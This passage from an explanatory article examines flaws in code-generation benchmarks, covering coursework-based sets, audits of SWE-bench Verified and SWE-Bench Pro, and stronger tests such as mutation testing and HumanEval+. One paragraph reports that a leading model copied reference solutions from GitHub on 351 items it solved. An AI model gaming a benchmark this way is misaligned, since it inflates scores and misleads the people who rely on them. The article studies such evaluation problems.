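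The benchmark also has only 2,298 `assert` statements for 1,119 problems, or about two each, compared with 7.7 in HumanEval. The notebooks came from students' repositories, so any hidden tests would usually be missing. A teacher can make up for having few tests by reading the code, but the benchmark relies only on the `assert` statements.

To grade a model on one problem, Chandel and colleagues put its code in the answer cell, left the correct answers to all the other problems in place, and ran the notebook. A mistake on one problem therefore could not make a later one fail. The model could also reuse code from the earlier answers, and the researchers found that it sometimes adapted one, including its comments.

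They tested their own model, JuPyT5, which is small by today's standards. The amount of context made a large difference:

| What the model saw | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three cells before the answer | 11.2% | 37.9% |
| The same three cells and the test cell | 33.4% | 77.5% |

Chandel and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. The first is that the model could see the tests its code had to pass. Students see the visible tests too, so the second row is closer to the original assignment. A test can also supply a detail that the text leaves out, and hiding such a test leaves the prompt underspecified. The second reason is that when the model couldn't see the test cell, it often added its own `assert` statements after its answer, and some of these were wrong. A wrong `assert` causes an error even when the function is correct, so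 at least some of the failures in the first row may be false rejects. The researchers suggested ignoring such statements but left that for later.

They also computed CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU for program code, for 100 attempts at each problem. The scores were at best weakly related to the share of attempts that passed the tests, so the teachers' tests measured something that text comparison largely missed.

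### Grading printed output instead

Most notebooks have no tests. In *Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) graded such notebooks by comparing what the code prints. Their test set, ExeDS, also comes from JuICe, but from the 659,000 scraped notebooks rather than the teachers' assignments.

The researchers first downloaded the data files that each notebook needed, ran the code, and kept only cells that produced text or numbers, since images are hard to compare. They removed solutions that were longer than five lines or used variables not found in the previous five cells. Many of the remaining cells had no adequate description, so two university students wrote new prompts. The students saw the surrounding code, the solution and its output, and described what the code does and what it should print. The researchers discarded cells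 that the students found hard to describe. In the resulting 534 items, an unknown notebook author wrote the solution, a student wrote the prompt, and the printed output is the label.

Scores from text comparison and from output comparison differed sharply:

| Model | BLEU | Exact match | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.9 | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| CodeGPT | 26.4 | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| JuPyT5 | 35.3 | 6.2% | 31.6% |

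CodeGPT scored higher than Codex on BLEU but produced the correct output less than half as often. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned CodeGPT and JuPyT5 on JuICe notebooks but could not fine-tune Codex. The fine-tuning probably helped CodeGPT and JuPyT5 imitate the style of the reference code, which raises BLEU scores whether or not the code works.

Comparing outputs also causes grading errors. The grader rounds numbers to two decimal places and removes explanatory text, but it still rejects many answers over presentation. Of 50 programs with wrong outputs, 12 printed too much and another 4 did the task but printed nothing. One task calls for the first ten items in a list of words sorted by frequency. The reference solution prints only the words, so the grader failed the model's program for printing each word with its count.

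A prompt can also omit a choice that changes the result. One ExeDS item asks for a mean cross-validation score, a classifier's average accuracy over several splits of the data, but does not say how many splits to use. The reference solution uses 10 and gets 0.779, while the model's code uses 5 and gets 0.773. Huang and colleagues consider the model's code correct apart from this setting. An earlier cell uses 10, so a careful reader might have guessed it. The students who wrote the prompts could see the solution, so they may not have noticed the omission.

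Incorrect programs can also pass. Each notebook has one set of data, so a program that reaches the right number by the wrong method is accepted. A teacher who writes `assert` statements can choose several inputs to expose different mistakes, including cases missing from the notebook's data.

### Course-based sets in 2026

Teachers sometimes grade things that neither output nor ordinary tests can show. For example, a homework task may require a particular technique so that students learn it, and a program that gets the right result another way does not meet the requirement. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) therefore combined an automatic grader with human readers in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*.

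One test set consists of ten homework assignments, with 53 tasks in total, from a second-year McGill University course that teaches the programming language OCaml. The prompts are the course's homework descriptions. The compiler and the automatic grader checked each answer first. Two experienced teaching assistants then read the code to see whether it met the stated requirements, such as avoiding a forbidden library function. To earn the top rating, "mastery", a program had to pass every test, use the required techniques and contain no redundant functions.

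OpenAI's o3-mini reached mastery on 73.6% of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 71.3% and GPT-4o on 69.8%. With 53 tasks, these gaps are too small to rank the three models. All three date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models perform at the end of 2026. The models' mistakes are more informative. In one assignment, GPT-4o used higher-order functions (functions that take other functions as inputs) even though the prompt prohibited them. A grader that checks only outputs would accept such a program if its output was correct.

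Some of the strictness has little to do with correctness. An answer with an extra test or an unneeded helper function loses the top rating, which makes sense in a course but means that 73.6% is not the share of working programs. The model also received a whole homework assignment at once, and code that did not compile earned nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that manual grading made their set much smaller than HumanEval. For each model, the assistants had to assess five attempts at each of the ten assignments.

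*CodeEval* takes only its approach from teaching. Brahman and Mahoor (2026) wrote all 602 prompts, reference solutions and original tests specifically for it, drawing on their experience of teaching and software development. The problems cover 24 areas of Python at three levels of difficulty, and a program earns partial credit for each test it passes.

The problems have an average of 2.4 tests each. The researchers report that these tests have 99.1% *coverage*, meaning that they execute nearly all the code they are supposed to check. Even tests with full coverage can miss bugs. The single test `largest_even([3, 8, 5, 2]) == 8` executes the reference's entire body, but the program that fails on negative numbers still passes it. For problems with simple inputs, Brahman and Mahoor also generated more tests by varying the input values, a technique that Liu and colleagues had used to strengthen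 HumanEval.

GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 90.5% overall and 82.8% on the advanced problems. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.0%, less than five points behind Claude Opus 4, so the set probably has little room left to separate the strongest current models. Cohere's Command R+ scored 50.2% on problems that ask for a class but only 3.3% on problems that ask for a function, which looks suspicious because functions are usually simpler. The grader may have mishandled the format of its answers, in which case most of those zeros would be false rejects.

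Larger assignments exist too, but few survive selection. For *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with about 2,800 problems from an online judge, a website that undergraduate computer science courses use to compile and test submitted programs. They kept about 100 that involve building a whole project, such as an interpreter or a management system. From these they selected 20 with clear specifications and thorough tests, and removed any whose tests a program could trick. The judge's record of past submissions helped them exclude problems that were too easy. Few repositories have a comparable record of how many people tried a task and failed.

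Experts then rewrote the prompts in a standard form for coding agents, which are models that can run commands and revise their work over many steps. The judge's tests account for 80% of the score. The other 20% comes from a review by scripts and a language model, which check for forbidden libraries and solutions that exploit gaps in the tests. The review automates part of what the assistants at McGill did by hand, but it makes part of the score depend on another model's output.

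The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5, scored 77.85 out of 100, while the overall acceptance rate across all the agents was 27.38%. The score can be much higher than the acceptance rate because it gives partial credit for each passed test. A project can pass most tests and still fail on speed or memory, so a single pass-or-fail verdict would hide much of the difference between agents.

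Some good assignments were never meant for automatic grading. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (Szych and Schwerk, 2026) adapts a university project in which students build an evolutionary tree from the DNA of different species. The instructor, Christopher Tralie, had published it in a collection called Nifty Assignments. His description suggests saving the tree as a drawing, which a script cannot easily compare. He had also advised students to save an intermediate result because calculating it takes several minutes. The researchers used that saved result as a checkpoint for grading and added a requirement to save the tree in a standard text format. They kept mainly the design of Tralie's project and wrote their own 14 prompts and seven tests.

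*ccbench* is a benchmark for coding agents from CodeCrafters, a company that sells exercises in which programmers rebuild well-known tools step by step. It uses the tests that the company's staff wrote to grade these exercises. Like a teacher's tests, they have to work for solutions that their author has never seen. They have an advantage over the tests in a one-off homework assignment, because paying customers have good reason to complain when a test rejects correct code.

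### How AI is changing the supply of coursework

JuICe depended on teachers who graded code automatically and students who wrote that code themselves, and both are becoming less common. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about computing assessment, describes a systems programming course with 700 students in which the instructor no longer grades the code of the final project. Students instead submit a video of the program and a written explanation of how their design meets the specification and how they tested it. One workshop participant said it is no longer possible to write programming assignments that resist AI. If more teachers grade this way, they will write fewer of the tests that made Data Science Problems possible.

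Students' solutions have also changed. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of UK undergraduates said they used generative AI to help with assessed work. Anyone who repeated JuICe's first procedure today would probably collect many reference solutions partly written by models. Scoring against those solutions with BLEU or exact match would favour models that write most like the ones the students used. Grading by running tests would avoid that bias, provided the teacher's tests did not assume one particular solution.

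## What people find when they read the items

The most direct way to check a test set is to have people read some of its items and judge whether each one is fair. This kind of review, called an *audit*, can catch faults that nobody thought to look for. But its result depends heavily on which items the reviewers read and what question they answer, and published audits differ on both.

### JuICe: scraped and curated examples side by side

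Agashe and colleagues judged 68% of their scraped training examples and 96% of the assignment-based ones solvable. Studies rarely assess both kinds of material on the same question.

They describe the evidence as "a sample of 50 examples from our train and dev splits", which could mean 50 from each or 50 in total. The percentages fit both readings, since 68% is 34 of 50 or 17 of 25, and 96% is 48 of 50 or 24 of 25. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly what true rates are compatible with samples this small. (They use Wilson's method, and Newcombe's extension of it for the difference.)

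| Sample size | Scraped examples solvable | Assignment examples solvable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from each | 54% to 79% | 87% to 99% | 13 to 42 points |
| 25 from each | 48% to 83% | 80% to 99% | 7 to 48 points |

Neither interval for the difference includes zero, so the assignment prompts probably are more complete, but the intervals are very wide and the size of the difference is uncertain. Agashe and colleagues don't say who did the judging or whether the judges were told which set an example came from. Even if they weren't told, a homework prompt is usually easy to recognise.

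Some of the scraped examples failed the check because they needed specialist knowledge, such as the mathematics behind music composition, which arguably makes them hard rather than faulty. An example can also be solvable even if its stored answer is wrong, so the 96% is no evidence that the stored answers were right.

### SWE-bench Verified: the 2024 screening

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a much larger effort, in which 93 software developers with Python experience read 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench items. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 items that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. They rated each item from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was underspecified and, separately, on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or more on either question meant that the item was unfit for use. The developers could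 also describe any other major problem in their own words.

One item, scikit-learn-14520, comes from a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they are missing something. The test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed) with specific wording. The developers had agreed on that wording in the pull request discussion, which is not part of the model's input.

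Three developers read each item, and OpenAI kept the most severe of their ratings. By that measure, 38.3% of the items had underspecified prompts and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the items because of these and other problems. From the roughly 540 that remained, it selected 500, taking as many of the harder items as possible and choosing the rest at random.

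The 61.1% figure is a poor estimate of how many scraped items have unfair tests, because an item was counted if just one of the three developers reviewing it flagged it. Each developer would have flagged about 27% of items if they had flagged independently, and 61% if all three had always agreed. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between. Aggarwal and Hu counted 112 removed items for which all three developers thought the tests were likely to reject valid solutions, the issue was clear and there was no other major problem. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous, though strict filtering was reasonable when it had plenty of items to spare.

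The screening removed many impossible items. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 33.2% of the Verified items with the best available agent software, compared with 16% of the original set. The new set had a smaller share of long tasks, which alone could have raised the score, but average scores also rose among items of similar estimated difficulty. This rise was clearest in the two easiest groups, which had enough items for a reliable comparison.

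### SWE-bench Verified: what the screening missed

Two later audits looked for faults among the 500 remaining items. The first, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the items were faulty. Brand and Denain found 85 items that none of the top five submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, read 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark. Including the items that only one or two of the five submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

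This method assumes that an item is sound if at least three of the five submissions solved it. The sample is also small. The 95% interval for 14 of 40 runs from 22% to 50%, so the 6% could be anything from about 4% to 9%. On the other hand, Brand and Denain judged harshly because they wanted an upper bound. They counted one item as faulty because the issue mentions a bug with negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes, an extension many programmers would consider fair.

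OpenAI's audit of February 2026 was more thorough. It covered the 138 items that o3, one of its models from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers read each item independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the items:

| Main fault | Share of the 138 items | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
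| Tests of behaviour that the prompt doesn't describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4% applies only to items that OpenAI selected because a strong model kept failing them, not to the whole benchmark. Models can fail repeatedly because a test rejects correct code, so such a sample contains a higher share of faulty items. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be in SWE-Gym, a training set built in much the same way as SWE-bench. A largely automated audit flagged the grader as prone to false rejects in 74.0% of the tasks that models never solved, but in only 19.5% of those they sometimes solved. When the researchers gave models 16 more attempts at the never-solved tasks, the rate was 79.2% for tasks that stayed unsolved and 34.4% for those that models then solved.

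OpenAI's audit gives a minimum error rate of 16%, based on the 82 faulty items it found among the 500. The rate would be that low only if the other 362 items were all sound. If one in ten of those were faulty too, the total would be 118 items, or 24%. The minimum depends on the engineers' verdicts being right, though two rounds of checking make it unlikely that many were wrong.

Even the lower bound is above Epoch AI's upper estimate. This is surprising because Brand and Denain read items that every top submission had failed, which one would expect to be faulty more often than OpenAI's items, some of which o3 solved some of the time. The most likely explanation is the number of readers. Over-strict tests are hard to spot because the reader has to imagine a correct solution that differs from the reference, and six engineers will think of more alternatives than one or two. Brand and Denain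 were also reassured that project maintainers had approved every change, but the maintainers had no reason to check whether the tests would accept other fixes.

All 82 items had passed review by three developers in 2024. The faults they missed are less damning of the review than they seem, because if each reader has an even chance of noticing a fault, one in eight will get past all three. In a set built from badly flawed material, that leaves many faults.

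### SWE-Bench Pro: three audits of one set

OpenAI audited the 731 public items of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, this time using models for much of the reading. An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 items. Two reviews of the flagged items followed. In one, AI agents that could run the tests and search the repository investigated each item several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers read each item and judged the prompt, tests and gold patch for themselves before seeing the automated analysis.

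According to OpenAI, the agent-assisted review judged 200 items broken (27.4% of the public set) and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The figure of about 30% is a round number between the two. Nobody gave the other 445 items a comparable review, so both counts may be too low.

The two reviews differed most over weak tests. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the public items, about 69, while the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%, about 30. Even the engineers' number may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a bad program that passes a weak test doesn't produce one.

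Weak tests are much more prominent in an independent audit, whose author had first tried the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Every benchmark is broken*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes that first attempt. The auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, asked it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5, and then personally checked the low-rated tasks. Of the 15 tasks rated 3 or below, two were false alarms and three needed expertise that the auditor lacked. One confirmed fault was in a task about finding IP addresses in a log. The reference solution accepts some addresses with leading zeros, contrary to the instructions, and no test includes such an address.

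The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, the same auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen items from it and urged people not to switch. The most common fault was weak tests, as in the NodeBB invitation item. Random sampling avoids the bias towards hard items in OpenAI's approach. But this audit relied on one model and one human reader, and its method began as a search for poor coverage, so finding a lot of it is unsurprising.

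Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, carried out the most labour-intensive review together with the AI company Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours ruling on suspected faults, each working in a programming language they use professionally. Across this review and the rounds of revision before and after it, the team repaired 391 items and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the public set.

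| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the prompt doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Prompt contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Prompt gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Weak or badly aimed tests | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 66% includes 223 items whose only individual change was to the files that control grading, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Some of those changes prevented crashes that would have failed correct code, but others were closer to routine maintenance, so not all of the 66% were broken. The first four rows of the table, which concern prompts and tests, add up to 212 items, or 29%.

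That is very close to OpenAI's estimate, but the match may be partly luck. The 212 items include 22 whose prompts revealed too much, a flaw that is not among the main categories OpenAI lists. Nobody can check whether the two teams flagged the same items because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks.

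The audits' counts of items with weak tests also differ. Dan and colleagues counted 34, close to the agent-assisted count and half the engineers' count. All three audits support the conclusion that a large minority of the items had serious faults, but they are much less reliable on how many of those faults make an item too hard and how many make it too easy.

Purpose-written sets need such reviews too. People had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, yet *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%). About 12 of the 28 depended on things outside the benchmark, and excluding them from the count of defective tasks lowers the rate to about 18%.

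### How models scored 80.3% with 30% of the items broken

OpenAI's July article also noted that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public items had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. R&D World (2026) lists 80.3% as the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If no model could pass a broken item, the highest possible score would be about 70%.

Scores have since risen further. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, gives 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The table shows the fewest broken items a model could have passed to reach each score on the 731 public items, assuming it passed every sound one.

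| Score | Items passed | Broken items passed, if 200 are broken | Broken items passed, if 249 are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.3% | 587 | at least 56 (28%) | at least 105 (42%) |
| 93.0% | 680 | at least 149 (75%) | at least 198 (80%) |

SWE-bench Verified has the same puzzle. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% there, so it must have passed about 60 of the 82 items that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

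Some broken items have weak tests, which are easier to pass, and this partly explains the high scores. If the engineers were right that 69 items mainly have weak tests, a model could pass those and the 482 sound items, for a total of 551. It would then need only 36 of the other 180 broken items to score 80.3%. But it would need 129 of them to score 93.0%, so weak tests alone cannot explain the newest scores.

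An over-strict test may still accept the solution that most programmers would write. For example, requiring a function to be named `get_user` when the prompt doesn't name it is unfair to anyone who chooses `fetch_user`. But many people would choose `get_user` anyway, and a model that has read the project's code may infer its naming conventions. Aggarwal and Hu used two models to flag over-strict items in SWE-bench Verified and found that the top 30 submissions still solved 31% of the flagged items on average.

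Dan and colleagues provide more direct evidence from 27 items whose prompts they had repaired. Before the repair, every combination of model and agent software they tried had failed 18 of the items, but at least one combination had passed each of the other nine. After the repair, all the leading systems solved 15 of the 18. So most of the original prompts had blocked the models, and a third had made success a matter of luck.

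Models may also supply the missing detail because it was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified items that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only` that is not explicitly requested in the prompt. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about possible memorisation to their SWE-Bench Pro scores.

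A model with internet access can look up solutions it hasn't memorized. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the items it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those items. Dan and colleagues don't link the copying to any published score, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the 80.3%.

Some items that reviewers called broken may not have been. Reviewers can overlook a convention elsewhere in the repository that settles an apparent ambiguity, and a capable agent that searches the code may find it. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the repositories for this reason, and the agents judged fewer items broken than the engineers did.

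Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes, and the mix probably differs between models, so subtracting the broken items can't correct a score. Two models that are equally good at fixing bugs could get different scores because one writes more like the original developers or has memorised more of their code. Dan and colleagues found that the best system, with the internet blocked, solved 99.4% of the 642 items that remained after cleaning. Memorised solutions may have helped there too, since the fixes are older than the models.

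### Where reading falls short

Careful readers often disagree. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories from the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected the suspected fault in 45 of the 200 items that reached them. Of these 45 false alarms, 26 were claims that the prompt gave away the solution. Such leaks are hard to define because they differ from helpful descriptions only in degree. *Benchmarks as Software* reports similar disagreement between models, with a kappa of 0.55 to 0.77 for pairs of inexpensive models judging whether a Terminal-Bench task has any fault.

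Fewer people have also looked for weak tests than for overly strict ones. Brand and Denain began with items that models had failed, and so did OpenAI in its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. This is an efficient way to find overly strict tests but a poor way to find weak ones, so these audits alone don't show that benchmarks mostly underrate models.

Some faults stay hidden until somebody tries the task. Dan and colleagues first had an AI agent compare each prompt with its tests and gold patch without running anything, and a person reviewed the results. This flagged 161 items. They then ran four combinations of model and agent software on every item and investigated the failures. This flagged 54 items, 39 of which had not been flagged in the first search.

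One fault found through the failed attempts was in a task from vuls, a security scanner. The task involves listing the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the program must use the name of its folder instead. The prompt's instructions were to keep names exactly as the system returned them, apart from surrounding spaces, so two of the agents reported `Sample.app`. The test's expected answer was `Sample`, because the original developer's code happened to remove `.app`.

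## What happens when the same programs face stronger tests

Researchers look for weak tests by running extra tests on programs that a grader has already accepted and counting how many programs fail. They use accepted programs because failed attempts can't reveal weak tests.

The loop version of `largest_even`, for example, passed both original tests but fails on the extra input `[-4, -3, -2]`. Nobody needs to interpret the prompt to see the error, so the method is more objective than an audit.

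However, the expected outputs usually come from the reference solution, so a bug in the reference produces a wrong test. The prompt must also cover the extra inputs, which it does not do for `[3, 5]` in `largest_even`. If the reference is correct and the prompt covers the inputs, the count of faulty programs is a minimum, because programs that pass the extra tests may have other bugs. Otherwise the count may be too high.

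### Instructors' tests and students' programs

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2018) re-graded programs from their own introductory programming course against stronger tests. Students had to submit tests with every program, which gave the researchers a large supply of extra tests. The programs came from four assignments: a measure of how similar two documents are, a simple recommendation system, commands for navigating a file system, and a version of MapReduce (a method for processing large datasets).

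Students' tests can be wrong too, so the researchers ran each student's set of tests on the instructor's solution and discarded any set that the solution failed. The remaining tests, together with the instructor's, rejected 89% of the MapReduce programs, compared with 28% for the instructor's tests alone.

Many of the new rejections were unfair. Suppose an assignment asks for a function that arranges numbers in a search tree, with smaller numbers on the left and larger ones on the right, but doesn't specify where duplicates go. A student who puts them on the left may write a test that requires this. If the instructor's solution happens to do the same, the test passes the check and then rejects every program that puts duplicates on the right. Comparing tests with a single correct solution can't expose over-strict tests like this one.

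To solve this problem, the researchers wrote several correct solutions per assignment, making them differ wherever the assignment allowed it. They trusted a student's tests only if all the solutions passed. When a trusted test still rejected a program that the instructor's tests had accepted, the researchers checked whether the test was fair. If it wasn't, they wrote another correct solution that failed the test, which ruled it out.

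| Assignment | Rejected by the instructor's tests | With student tests checked against one solution | With student tests checked against several solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document similarity | 34% | 98% | 46% |
| Recommendations | 35% | 97% | 35% |
| File system | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| MapReduce | 28% | 89% | 57% |

If the last column is right, about 40% of the MapReduce programs that passed the instructor's tests were wrong, as were 18% of those for document similarity and 5% of those for the file system. The instructors had refined these tests over several years, yet 63% of the students on the document assignment wrote tests that caught at least one faulty program the instructor's tests had missed.

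No student's tests for the recommendation assignment passed the final check. The researchers accepted or discarded each student's tests as a whole, so one unfair test was enough to exclude many good ones. This left them with nothing stronger to run, which makes the assignment's tests look perfect when they may not be.

*Fuzz Testing Projects in Massive Courses* (Sridhara, Hou and colleagues, 2016) shows why instructors miss so many mistakes. It covers a project in a much larger class, an introductory course with 1,400 students at the University of California, Berkeley. For the hardest question, students had to write the main loop of a dice game. They could run nine hand-written tests, followed by a *fuzz test*, which simulated 100 random games and compared the results with those of the staff's solution.

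Of the students who attempted the question, 48.4% at some point had a program that passed all nine hand-written tests but contained an error that random games revealed. These were drafts, and the hand-written tests were meant to highlight particular difficulties, so this isn't the error rate of finished homework. But it suggests that a benchmark with only the hand-written tests could accept incorrect programs. Data Science Problems, the notebook benchmark built from coursework, has only about two assertions per problem.

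Sridhara and colleagues later ran 1,000 random games on 173,468 saved versions of students' code and found 1,235 distinct errors. The ten most common accounted for 41% of the faulty versions, and no instructor could be expected to foresee the many rarer ones. Some errors appeared only with unusual inputs. For example, one rule of the game used the tens digit of a score, and some programs calculated it incorrectly for three-digit scores, which no game tested until number 546. The 100 games that students had been given caught only 92.7% of the faulty versions, so some students received full credit for incorrect programs.

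A large pool of submissions helps because each one is a separate attempt at the same prompt. If two accepted programs give different answers to a valid input that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. An instructor can then examine that input and turn it into a test without having anticipated the mistake.

### Testing the tests with artificial bugs

A new assignment has no earlier submissions to learn from. Instructors can write faulty programs to see whether their tests catch the faults, but Perretta, DeOrio and colleagues describe this as slow and error-prone in *On the Use of Mutation Analysis for Evaluating Student Test Suite Quality*. *Mutation testing* automates the work with a tool that creates many slightly changed versions of a correct program, called *mutants*. If a mutant behaves incorrectly but passes every test, the tests have a gap.

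One mutant of the `largest_even` reference changes `n % 2` to `n % 1`. Every whole number leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 1, so this mutant returns the largest number in the list whether it is even or odd. It passes both original tests because 8 and 10 are the largest numbers in their lists. Adding `assert largest_even([4, 9]) == 4` catches the mutant.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so someone has to recognise and ignore them. For example, changing `== 0` to `<= 0` has no effect here, because dividing by 2 never leaves a negative remainder in Python. Mutants also don't cover some realistic mistakes. The three tests now catch the common one-token changes that alter the reference's behaviour, but they still accept the loop program. That program wrongly starts from 0, a mistake that mutating the reference can't reproduce because the reference has no starting value to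 change.

*Simulating Student Mistakes to Evaluate the Fairness of Automated Grading*, by Clegg, North and colleagues, proposed checking automatic graders with mutants modelled on beginners' errors. Clegg, McMinn and Fraser (2020) then used mutants in *The Influence of Test Suite Properties on Automated Grading of Programming Exercises* to measure how much a grade depends on the choice of tests. They mutated nine Java classes and graded each mutant with many random selections from a pool of student-written tests, awarding marks in proportion to the tests passed. An average mutant lost 3.5 marks out of 100, and its grade varied between selections with a standard deviation of 2.9 marks, so the choice of tests affected the grade almost as much as the bug did.

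Most benchmarks require a program to pass every test, so this kind of variation affects them differently. Clegg and colleagues describe a function that should return the absolute value of a number but leaves negative numbers unchanged. It earns 33%, 50% or 67% depending on how many tests use a negative number. A benchmark would reject it in all three cases, but would accept it if none of the tests used a negative number.

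Mutants are a good substitute for students' mistakes only if the two are similar. In the doctoral thesis *The Application of Mutation Testing to Enhance the Automated Assessment of Introductory Programming Assignments*, Clegg (2021) compared them using 184 faulty student programs for five Java classes. For 181 of them, every test the program failed also caught at least one mutant. The other three programs omitted the word `public` from a line that every test depended on.

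This comparison included only student programs that had failed at least one test, so it can't show whether mutants resemble the mistakes that tests miss. When Clegg drew random selections of tests, those that caught more mutants usually also caught more faulty student programs. But the correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 between classes, with an average of 0.58. Coverage had the same average correlation.

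### HumanEval and MBPP

Liu and colleagues applied the same approach to HumanEval with a tool called EvalPlus. For each item, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, asked for new inputs that might expose bugs, and got about 30. The tool then repeatedly altered these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, and discarded any that broke the item's written input conditions. The researchers also rewrote and tested all the reference solutions, since these supplied the expected outputs. The resulting test set, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per item by their count, up from 9.6.

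Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models. The table shows four of the strongest, with one attempt per item.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Accepted programs that the new tests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 145 (14%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 of 117 (6%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 of 120 (12%) |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 120 (13%) |

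The drop in scores is much better established than the change in the models' order. Liu and colleagues emphasise that Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama overtook ChatGPT, but the evidence for this is thin. WizardCoder-CodeLlama's lead is only two items. When the researchers instead estimated pass@1 from many random attempts, neither model overtook ChatGPT, because WizardCoder-CodeLlama stayed well behind it (54.5% to 62.5%) and Phind-CodeLlama was ahead of it on both versions of the benchmark.

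The researchers also looked for a small selection of the new tests that would work nearly as well as the full set. They tried several ways of choosing tests to add to the original ones:

| Tests | Average per item | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Added tests chosen for coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Added tests chosen to catch mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Added tests chosen to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
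| All tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Choosing tests for coverage made little difference. Choosing tests that caught mutants worked better, and choosing tests that caught real mistakes by other models worked best by far. About four well-chosen tests per item accounted for most of the drop in GPT-4's score, so the number of tests matters much less than whether they catch the mistakes programs actually contain.

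Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) is another hand-written benchmark. Crowd workers wrote its short Python tasks, each with three tests. The EvalPlus team later released MBPP+, a version with 35 times as many tests, according to *DolphCoder* (2024).

In a November 2026 audit reported in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found that even these stronger tests are imperfect. Farrag was repeating Jin and Chen's study of how often language models reject correct code, and first had to check that the reference programs, which were supposed to be correct, actually were. Of these programs, 17 of 164 from HumanEval and 8 of 91 from MBPP failed the strongest public tests available.

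Not all of these programs were wrong. Farrag compared the programs the audit had set aside with their written requirements and confirmed 19 defects. In another eight cases the requirements did not specify the input or the correct answer, and in three the tests' expected output was wrong. A failure on a stronger test is therefore good evidence of a bug, but it still needs checking.

The stronger tests also missed many defects. Later checks found defects in 79 of the 424 programs that had passed the audit. This group includes Java translations of HumanEval and programs from a smaller benchmark. Twenty-nine of the 79 failed only at a numeric limit, for example with integers too large for Java to store, which some people would excuse. Excluding those leaves 50 defective programs, or 12% of the 424. Farrag searched mainly among programs that language models had rejected, so there may be more defective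 programs. In one MBPP case, the MBPP+ reference had the same defect as the program under test, so comparing the two could not reveal it.

The audit also found a much simpler failure in Jin and Chen's release of MBPP programs, where the grading code never called the function containing each item's three assertions. Any program that loaded without an error therefore passed, including 252 programs that were supposed to be buggy. When Farrag called the function, none of the 252 passed. The fault was in that release, not in MBPP itself.

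### Contest problems

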